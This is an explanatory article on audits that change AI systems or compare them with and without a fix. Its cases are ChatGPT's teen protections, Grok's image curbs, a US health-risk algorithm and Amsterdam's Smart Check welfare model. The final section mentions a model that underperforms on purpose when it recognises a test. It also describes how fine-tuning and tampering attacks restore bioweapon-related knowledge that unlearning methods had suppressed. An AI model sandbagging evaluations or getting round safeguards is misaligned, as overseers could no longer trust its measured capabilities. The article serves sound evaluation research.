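# Auditing deployed AI systems by changing them and testing mitigations

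## Audits that change the system, and what they must show

An audit of an AI system is an independent assessment of how the system behaves against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable for the result. In most audits, the auditor leaves the system unchanged, sends it inputs and looks for patterns in the outputs, such as worse answers for one group of users. In a smaller number, the auditor retrains or alters the system, or compares it with and without a proposed fix, to find out what causes a harm and whether the fix reduces it. This kind of audit is most useful when a company says it has dealt with a problem and someone outside the company wants to check.

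OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, made an announcement of this sort on 18 August 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) the company promised "stronger built-in safety protections" for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the advocacy group Common Sense Media, had already put a large set of prompts to teen accounts in July and early August. After the launch it put the same prompts to the same kinds of accounts again. Among them were 201 messages about mental health for which three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that a good reply should point the teenager to outside help. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives these shares of replies to the 201 messages:

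| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The Institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to stop marketing it. OpenAI rejected the testing as unrepresentative. The company said its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18 users over the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*).

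Both sets of figures can be right. The Institute used a psychiatrist's fixed list of prompts, while OpenAI was describing what real teenagers saw, and teenagers don't ask about everything on that list equally often. In the Institute's tests, hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on substance-use prompts, so the direction of the overall figure depends on what teenagers ask about. If OpenAI was counting displays rather than the share of conversations that contained one, its figure would also rise whenever more teenagers used the product or more of them were in distress.

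Neither side's figures isolate the effect of the new teen settings. The Institute concedes in its list of limitations that it ran its two rounds of testing one after the other, so its results could also reflect any change to the underlying model between July and late September.

### What counts as an audit by modification

Researchers disagree about what an audit must include. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as the systematic evaluation of a system against criteria fixed beforehand. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, follows earlier work in treating a thorough performance analysis as only part of an audit, because the organisation under assessment must also face consequences or have to act on the outcome. An outsider with no legal powers can usually impose one consequence,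 publicity, which *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) treats as a sanction in its own right.

Auditors also differ in how independent they are. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation; external auditors, whom it hires; and third parties, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. The Youth AI Safety Institute is a third party, but it discloses in *How we conduct AI risk assessments* that some of its money comes from makers of the technologies it evaluates. The institute says these funders have no control over what it publishes.

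A *mitigation* is a change to a system intended to reduce a stated harm. If the harm isn't stated, nobody can say what would count as success. A *harm measure* is a number that represents the harm in a test, such as the share of replies without a hotline or the count of outputs that a filter flags. This number can change even when the harm does not.

In an *audit by modification*, either the auditor or the developer changes the system, or what it delivers to users, and the auditor compares the result with the unchanged version.

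The Institute's work on ChatGPT includes examples of several activities related to this kind of audit. Its post-launch figures, taken alone, are input-output testing. They show that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals in September, a serious finding about the product at the time. This testing can't establish whether the teen settings caused the misses, and the miss rate was already 23% before the launch.

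A developer's internal product test looks more like an audit by modification, because the developer changes the system and compares versions. The Institute's testers came across one by accident. During a conversation about hearing voices and not sleeping for four days, ChatGPT's interface showed the supposed teenager two replies to choose between, with the notice "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT." Such tests may be better experiments than any an outsider could run, since the company controls which user gets which version. But the company also picks the measure (here, which reply the user likes better) and decides whether anyone outside sees the result.

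An affiliate of the Institute read more than 31 OpenAI policies, along with blog posts and marketing material, and found, for instance, that OpenAI rules out advertising to teenagers in its help articles but makes no such commitment in its legal documents. This document review is evidence about what the company has bound itself to do, not about how its software behaves.

The Institute's before-and-after comparison is a borderline case. OpenAI made a change and the Institute, an outsider, compared the two states, but the old state no longer existed by the time the Institute tested the new one, so the two could not be run side by side.

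### Three questions

A claim that a mitigation works raises three questions: whether the system changed, whether the measure of harm changed, and whether the harm itself changed. A study can answer one of these well without addressing the others.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a system has changed. In January 2026, the social media company X was under criticism because users of the chatbot Grok were making sexualised images of real people. X said on 14 January that it had put technical measures in place, according to Desmarais (2026) in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine journalists then tested Grok. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for degrading versions, on 14–16 January and again on 27–28 January, according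 to The Independent. Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. X and its sister company xAI did not respond to questions about what, if anything, they had changed between the two rounds.

This is good evidence that the harm continued after the announcement, but it reveals little about the mitigation's effect. Reuters had no figure from before the curbs, and with so few attempts, the small drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. Even if the drop was real, nobody outside the company could say which change caused it.

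A product can also have a mitigation that is not yet active on the account being tested. The Institute linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and held conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but the promised alerts to parents did not come. OpenAI replied that alerts start only about three hours after the accounts are linked. When the Institute checked, some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. There was a similar dispute over age prediction, which is supposed to move under-18s who register as adults into the teen version. Testers posed as young teenagers on adult accounts for seven days without being moved. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks.

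If OpenAI is right about the delays, the Institute did some of its testing before the mitigation was running in ChatGPT. That matters a good deal for judging whether the alert system works once it is on, but much less to a parent whose child has a crisis in the first hour.

The table above is fairly informative about whether the harm measure changed, with some cautions. Chatbots give different replies to the same prompt on different runs, so small changes mean little. The fall in "any resource" from 77% to 74% is about six prompts out of 201. The fall in hotline mentions is about twenty prompts, and the steep drop on depression prompts is hard to attribute to chance. Testers scored the replies by hand, and the Institute did not calculate how often two testers agreed. Advice to involve a trusted adult also became more common while hotline mentions became rarer, so someone who chose the measure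 after seeing the results could have reported either an improvement or a decline, which is a reason to choose it beforehand.

Nobody in this dispute measured the harm itself, which is roughly that a teenager in danger does not get help. A hotline number in a reply is a reasonable proxy for help, but a reply can include one without the teenager getting any. The psychiatrists judged that none of the Institute's 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder called for a crisis resource, yet ChatGPT supplied one in 27 cases. A developer could raise its referral figures by attaching a hotline to every reply, but teenagers might by then have stopped reading it. The Institute itself warns on its methods page that a company can improve its score on a benchmark, a standard test set, without removing the underlying harm.

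### How a measure can improve while the harm stays put

Suppose a company uses an automatic detector to count harmful outputs from its chatbot. The detector never flags a harmless output, but it misses some harmful ones. It flags 100 outputs in the month before a fix and 50 in the month after, and the company reports that it has cut harmful outputs by half.

The number of flags depends on two things:

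flagged outputs = harmful outputs × detection rate

Before the fix the detector caught 80% of harmful outputs, so the true number was 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125. After the fix it caught only 40%, so the true number was still 50 ÷ 0.4 = 125. This could happen if the fix removed crude wording that the detector recognised but left the same content in politer language. Conversely, if a company improves its detector while fixing its chatbot, the number of detected outputs may rise even as the harm falls.

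To catch the error, the auditor needs an estimate of the detection rate in both months. The auditor can get this by having people read a random sample of all the outputs, including those the detector passed. For rare harms, that takes a lot of reading. If the 125 harmful outputs were among 10,000, a sample of 1,000 would contain about twelve of them, and that count would typically vary by three or four in either direction by chance.

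### Compared with what?

Even a perfect measure leaves a further problem. The effect of a mitigation is the difference between the harm that occurs with it and the harm that would have occurred, over the same period and among the same people, without it. Before-and-after figures supply something else. For a fix that arrives in August, with measurements in July and September, the relation is:

(September with fix) − (July without fix) = [(September with fix) − (September without fix)] + [(September without fix) − (July without fix)]

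The left-hand side is the change a before-and-after study observes. On the right, the first bracket is the effect of the fix and the second is drift, the change that would have happened anyway. For ChatGPT, drift could include a new version of the underlying model. In figures from real use, like OpenAI's, it could also include the return to school. Both brackets contain the September value without the fix, which is unobserved, so even careful measurements in July and September can't separate the effect of the fix from drift.

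Drift can make a successful fix look like a failure as easily as the reverse. In another invented example, harm is 100 in July and 120 in September with the fix, but would have reached 140 without it. A before-and-after comparison shows harm rising by 20, even though the fix prevented 20.

To fill this gap, the auditor needs a *control condition*, the version without the change, to run or observe alongside the changed version. It is hard to make sure that the two conditions are otherwise alike. If teenagers could choose whether to switch the new protections on, those who did might already be more cautious or have more watchful parents, and so would come to less harm even without the protections.

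*Random assignment* deals with this by using chance to determine who gets which version. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) describes randomised controlled trials of machine-learning systems, in which researchers randomly assign participants to the system or to one or more comparison conditions and compare how they fare. Cautious teenagers, troubled teenagers and teenagers with watchful parents end up in the groups in roughly equal proportions, and the larger the groups, the closer the balance. This holds even for characteristics that nobody recorded. Because the groups are studied over the same weeks, drift affects them all and cancels out in the comparison.

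The design can still fail in practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways AI trials in particular go wrong: people in the control group get hold of the AI system elsewhere, participants influence one another, or the developer updates the model halfway through. Its remedies include holding the model version fixed, monitoring what participants actually use, and randomising at the level where people affect each other. A trial of a homework chatbot, for example, might randomise whole classes rather than individual pupils. Such a trial needs many classes, but *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* points out that a research team's partner organisation may consist of a single group.

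An auditor with access to a model both with and without a mitigation can give each version the same prompt many times and compare the answers. No users take part, so the auditor does not need to assign them at random and only has to average out the variation between runs. An outsider with access to neither version can sometimes approximate this with *matched pairs*, two runs alike in everything the auditor controls except the mitigation, as researchers have done with Meta's advertising system. These comparisons are easy to run and control, but they measure only the system's output. Finding out whether a changed reply affects the person reading it requires a study with people.

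A control condition does not fix a bad measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls a sound causal estimate on a badly chosen outcome "a credible answer to the wrong question". If the company with the invented detector had randomly assigned its users to the old and new chatbots, it would still have found half as many flags among users of the new one and drawn the wrong conclusion.

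### What an auditor can reach, and so what an auditor can change

An auditor's access determines which of these comparisons they can make. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish four main kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

An auditor with *black-box access* can only send inputs and see outputs. The auditor cannot change the model but can change anything an ordinary user controls, such as the wording of a request, the age on an account, or a safety setting that users can turn off. If the company keeps an old and a new version available at the same time, the auditor can also compare them.

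*Grey-box access* also lets auditors see some internal values, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word. They can make the same modifications as with black-box access but measure the effects more precisely. For example, if a safeguard made a harmful answer less likely but the answer still appeared in a few dozen test runs, auditors could see the drop in the probabilities.

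*White-box access* lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activity, and retrain or otherwise modify the model. One common method is *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of examples, which can show whether an ability that seemed gone comes back. Another is to alter the internal activity directly while the model runs. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model over the internet without seeing its weights, and Cen and Alur treat this as a separate level between black-box access and access to the weights.

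*Outside-the-box access* covers the training data, code, documents, internal test results and deployment details that surround a model. By itself it does not let auditors change the running system. But an auditor who has the data and code can train a new copy that differs in one respect, such as the outcome it learns to predict, and compare it with the original. Casper and colleagues add that auditors can better judge a developer's attempt to fix a flaw if they have the data used for the fix and the model's weights from before and after it. The old weights, which the developer already has, serve as a control condition.

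The US telecommunications agency NTIA said in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. Input and output data may be enough to examine whether a system's results are unlawfully discriminatory, while other questions may require access to the model's components or to "refinements and modifications" of it. How much access auditors need is still disputed.

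An outside auditor with no access from the company can still intervene in one place, the user's own screen. A browser extension, a small program that a volunteer installs, can hide, reorder or relabel what a platform sends before the volunteer sees it. This changes what the platform's ranking system delivers while leaving the system itself unchanged. The auditor can randomly assign volunteers to see either the altered page or the original, which provides a control condition without the company's help.

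## Retraining a decision model with a new target or reweighted data

The models that hospitals and welfare offices use to rank people by risk are well suited to retraining with one design choice changed, because they are much smaller than chatbots and cheap to train. The data are harder to get. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence on how public-sector systems behave in use.

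A retrained model can differ from the original in the outcome it learns to predict (its *training target*) or in the examples it learns from. Researchers auditing a US health algorithm changed the target. The city of Amsterdam changed how much each example counted in a model for screening welfare applications. Both changes improved the chosen harm measure in tests on past data, but the improvement did not hold when Amsterdam tried its model on new applicants.

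### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use commercial software to identify the patients most at risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such product at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. The paper does not name the product, but in the record of a 2024 hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee attributes it to Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

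The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. For each patient, they could see the risk score, the insurance claims used to calculate it, and the following year's diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. They also knew which outcome the manufacturer had trained the model to predict. A customer of the manufacturer gave them this outside-the-box access. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

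At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Diagnosis counts can mislead because they depend on who sees a doctor, but blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

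Race was not among the model's inputs. The disparity came from the training target, a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The model predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill Black patients were. To explain the spending gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and child care, and to problems of trust and bias between doctors and Black patients.

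To test how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the hospital's data and evaluated them on the remaining third. The models were trained without race and differed only in their target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Training target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
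|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The total-cost model is a better control than the manufacturer's own product, which was trained on a different, national dataset. That difference alone could have changed which patients scored highest. The total-cost and chronic-conditions models share the same data and method, so the near-doubling from 14.1% to 26.7% must come from the change of target. The table also shows that the patients the chronic-conditions model selects account for a smaller share of spending, which is a drawback for a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

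### Where the 84% comes from

After finishing this work, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Comparing patients with the same risk score, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758:

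(48,772 − 7,758) ÷ 48,772 = 0.84

The 84% is the fall in one measure of harm, the excess illness of Black patients at a given score. Only the target changed, so drift can't explain the fall. Some improvement was likely from the start, however, because the new target includes health and the measure counts illnesses. The target and the measure may also both miss some of Black patients' illnesses. If Black patients see doctors less often, some of their conditions are never recorded, and a model trained on those records can't correct for the omission.

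The paper's abstract gives different figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients selected for extra help. These come from a simulation at the hospital that involved no retraining. The researchers kept the original scores and the 97th-percentile cut-off, and compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, the two swapped places. The researchers repeated this until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The swaps rely on patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to forecast, which no working model can know in advance. The increase measures how unequal the original selection was, and the retrained models selected a share of Black patients far below 46.5%.

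All these figures describe predictions. The study did not measure whether a retrained model got more Black patients into the programme, or whether they were healthier afterwards. Doctors help decide who enrols, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled at this hospital were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each score band had been chosen. The doctors were correcting only a little of the bias, which suggests that a better score could help, though how much would depend on how doctors used it.

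There is little follow-up evidence. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to put the improvements into a future version. On 25 October 2019, the day the paper appeared, two New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to their letter, quoted in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Over four years later, Obermeyer (2024) told the Senate Finance Committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. He also testified that it was unclear whether this one was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*. His written testimony gives no results from a rollout, so the 84% is still a prototype result.

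Obermeyer also argued that buyers and regulators can audit such software without looking inside it. They can require the developer to state what the model predicts, then check the predictions against outcomes for each group. This would prevent developers from selling a forecast of costs as a forecast of health needs. The check would have exposed the problem in this case, but testing a remedy still required retraining the model.

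### Smart Check and four measures of fairness

Amsterdam's city government knew about such problems when it began designing Smart Check, a system for screening welfare applications, in 2019. A few years earlier, the Dutch government had started wrongly accusing parents of childcare benefit fraud, eventually nearly 35,000 of them, in a scandal that involved a risk-profiling algorithm. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations, describes how the city tried to do better. Caseworkers in Amsterdam decide which welfare applications to pass to investigators, who can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworkers' first screening, send fewer people to the investigators, and be right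 about more of them.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out nationality, gender and age. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's own guide for developers, warns that leaving out such characteristics is often not enough, because others can stand in for them. In its example, a school stops using nationality to select applicants but continues to reject foreigners, because its model still uses their postcodes.

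Before going live, the city ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The model turned out to be biased against applicants with a migration background. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical companion to the joint investigation, gives four measures for the original model:

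| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not warrant investigation (the false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The last three rows all give the number of wrongly flagged applicants, divided by different totals. Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 53, and about 18 of those flags were wrong. Dividing 17.68 by 53.04 gives 33.33%, the share of flags that were wrong. The false positive rate instead divides by the number of applicants who did not warrant investigation. Since 17.68 is 43.88% of that number, it must be 17.68 ÷ 0.4388 = 40.3 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants. The same calculation for Dutch applicants gives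 13.70 ÷ 0.2586 = 53.0.

The investigators therefore judged that 59.7% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47.0% of the Dutch ones in these data warranted investigation. This share is each group's *base rate*. Both base rates are far above the share of people caseworkers normally flagged, about 7%, so the table is a poor guide to how often the model would flag ordinary applicants.

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth, because flagged Dutch applicants were more likely than flagged non-Dutch applicants to have done nothing wrong. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged among all applicants, and about 70% more likely among those who did not warrant investigation.

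The city chose to equalise the second measure, wrong flags as a share of all applicants, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but achieving it doesn't guarantee that anyone is better off, because a city could equalise the measure by wrongly flagging more Dutch applicants.

### How the reweighting worked

The city then retrained the model on *reweighted* data, in which some past cases counted for more than others. Among cases that had warranted investigation, the city gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among cases that had not warranted investigation.

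A common way to set such weights is to calculate how many cases each combination of nationality and outcome would contain if the two were unrelated, then divide by the actual number. Suppose there are 100 past cases, 60 Western and 40 non-Western, and half warranted investigation. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, half of the cases in each nationality group would have warranted it.

| Invented group of past cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
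|---|---|---|---|
| Western, warranted investigation | 24 | 30 | 1.25 |
| Western, did not | 36 | 30 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, warranted investigation | 26 | 20 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, did not | 14 | 20 | 1.43 |

Training adjusts the model to minimize its total error on past cases, with the error on each case multiplied by that case's weight. Wrongly giving a high score to one of the 14 blameless non-Western applicants now adds 1.43 times as much to that total as before. The model still has no access to nationality, but if, say, a large number of past addresses had been standing in for it, having many past addresses would now add less to the score.

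The method removes the link between nationality and outcome from the training data, whether or not the link reflects a real difference between groups. If the link came from biased past investigations, the new model should be more accurate about non-Western applicants. If one group did make more errors on its applications, the new model will be less accurate, and the city has to decide whether equal treatment is worth the lost accuracy.

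Smart Check passed its retest. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, according to the Pulitzer Center article. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national algorithm register, the City of Amsterdam told the public that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

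The gap in the share of flags that were wrong, however, had grown substantially. So had a gap the city had not checked, in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by migration background would not ensure fairness for smaller groups such as migrant women, and that biases in those groups would be hard to detect.

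### What the impossibility theorems prove

The theorems behind this trade-off prove something narrower than Lighthouse Reports claims. It calls the trade-off "mathematically guaranteed" and argues that, where base rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate always increases bias in the share of flags that are wrong, the share of people flagged, or both.

They came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. COMPAS's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with an equation that holds for any system that flags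 people:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [wrong flags ÷ right flags] × share of true cases flagged

For Smart Check's original model, this gives 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Dutch ones, in line with the published rates. If flags were equally reliable in both groups and the model caught the same share of true cases in each, the second and third terms would be the same for both groups. The first would still differ because the base rates do, so the false positive rates would differ too. Chouldechova's result is that when base rates differ, a model whose flags are equally reliable in both groups cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same rate of missed cases in both. A system that never flags anyone wrongly is an exception.

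Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions. Among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% should turn out to be true cases. The average score of true cases should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of everyone else. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. They can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of those two situations. The result applies to human judgement as well as software.

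Under both theorems, groups can still be equal on some measures of fairness at once. For example, a model could flag 30 of every 100 applicants in each nationality group, 10 of them wrongly. The groups would then be equal on three of the four measures in the Amsterdam table, whatever their base rates. Only the false positive rates would differ, at 10 ÷ 40.3 = 25% and 10 ÷ 53.0 = 19%.

Nor do the theorems say that narrowing one gap must widen another. Suppose a better model caught 80% of true cases in both groups, with false positive rates of 20% for non-Dutch and 15% for Dutch applicants. With the base rates above, every gap would be smaller than in the original Smart Check:

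| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | Invented better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 10.3 |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| Wrong flags, of those flagged | 6.3 | 3.0 |

A simpler explanation for what happened in Amsterdam is that reweighting gives a model no new information about applicants, so it mostly shifts flags from one group to the other. Flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often, and flagging more of these applicants, presumably ones with weaker signs of a problem, would widen that gap. A city in this position faces a trade-off, but collecting better data might reduce it.

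### The live pilot

Smart Check screened all incoming applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports (the city's register entry gives April to July). This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Both gaps were the reverse of the original model's. Smart Check also sent more people to investigators than before, and the share who warranted investigation hardly improved. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

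The reweighted model showed almost no nationality gap in its retest, but a gap against Dutch applicants appeared in the pilot. The case is widely cited as a bias that reversed, partly because accounts compare the pilot with the model before it was reweighted. The change in the gender gap is harder to explain, because the city never reweighted for gender and men were still at a disadvantage in the retest. Something other than the reweighting must have changed between the retest and the pilot.

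The gender gap could be due to chance. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot, and only the wrongly flagged ones count toward this measure. Suppose that half the applicants were women and that the model had no real gender bias. If it wrongly flagged 10% of everyone, a gap of 22% or more in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. If it wrongly flagged 30%, that would happen about one time in a hundred. So the strength of the evidence for a real gender gap depends on the overall rate of wrong flags, which the 22% figure doesn't show. The same is true for nationality, where a smaller non-Dutch group would make the comparison even less precise.

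The flagging threshold is a better explanation for the excess of investigations. More than half the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, but caseworkers flagged only roughly 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data scores ordinary applicants too high. If 7% were the true base rate and nothing else differed, the odds at a score of 0.56 would fall from 0.56 ÷ 0.44 = 1.27 to 1.27 × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) = 0.096, a probability of about 9%. To flag only applicants with a real probability of 56% or more, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports agrees that the threshold was too low and says that the city could easily have raised it. On its own, a low threshold could explain why the errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch applicants only if those groups had unusually many scores just above it.

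The training data may also have been unrepresentative of those applicants, because it contained only people whom the city had already chosen to investigate. The city's analysis found that caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others, so the data would contain too many Dutch people and women who had done nothing wrong. A model trained on it would score both groups too low, which fits the original model's bias against non-Dutch applicants and men. Reweighting could correct for this by nationality in the old data but overcorrect among new applicants. This account is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the gender gap reversed in the pilot.

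Investigators' judgement is another possible explanation, because a flag counts as wrong only if an investigator decides that the application was fine. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Investigators rechecking old files with nothing at stake may have judged differently from those handling live cases.

The threshold is the best of these explanations for the model's poor performance. The published results don't settle the cause of the new bias, because the main comparison changed both the model and the applicants. Scoring the pilot applications with the original model as well would have separated the effects of these two changes, provided that investigators also checked the people whom only the original model flagged. Having caseworkers screen the same applications independently would have provided another control. According to the Pulitzer Center article,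 a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare them. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Instead, the city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased.

### Running an audit through the city's own staff

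The journalists gained access to Smart Check through a public records request in 2023. The city disclosed the system's code, its documentation and several versions of the model. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, which outsiders needed to check the results. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists therefore wrote their own tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real data and sent back totals. The totals covered eight demographic splits in the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, for the model before and after reweighting.

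This arrangement let outsiders choose the questions, which is how they found the effect on parents. But they had to trust the city to run the tests honestly. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering, and the totals largely agreed with the city's internal reports, some of which were unflattering to the city.

A more serious weakness was that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they supported the same conclusions. The city also could not recreate the original split between training and test cases. If a rerun of the test included some training cases, the model would look better than it was, because it had already learned from their outcomes.

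## Altering a language model to see whether a safeguard removed an ability or hid it

Amsterdam retrained its model to try to fix it, but auditors of language models also retrain models to find out how someone else's fix changed them.

Suppose a chatbot fails every question an auditor asks about making a biological weapon. It may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but have learned to refuse or answer badly whenever the subject comes up. (A model that recognises a test and underperforms on purpose would look the same.) Whether the knowledge is missing or hidden matters because a user may find a jailbreak, a wording that gets past the safeguard, and anyone who holds the model's weights may be able to train the safeguard away.

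A single successful prompt proves that a model has an ability, but auditors can't rule an ability out by prompting alone, because there are more possible prompts of just 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) than particles in the known universe. An auditor with white-box access can instead fine-tune the model or disturb its internal activity, which researchers call *model tampering*. If the ability comes back easily, the safeguard probably hid it rather than removed it.

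### Reversing eight removal methods

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested eight methods of *unlearning*, which means training a finished model to lose some of its knowledge and keep the rest. They used each method on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Gradient difference, for example, trains the model to do worse on the unwanted material and well on other text. Representation rerouting scrambles the model's internal activity when the subject comes up. Tamper attack resistance trains the model against simulated attempts to retrain it. The researchers saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65.

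They then attacked the models in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself. Two disturbed its internal activity, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on either biology papers or unrelated text. They measured harm with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. The table shows the best version from each method.

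| Method | WMDP-Bio score after removal | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Representation misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
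| Representation misdirection with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

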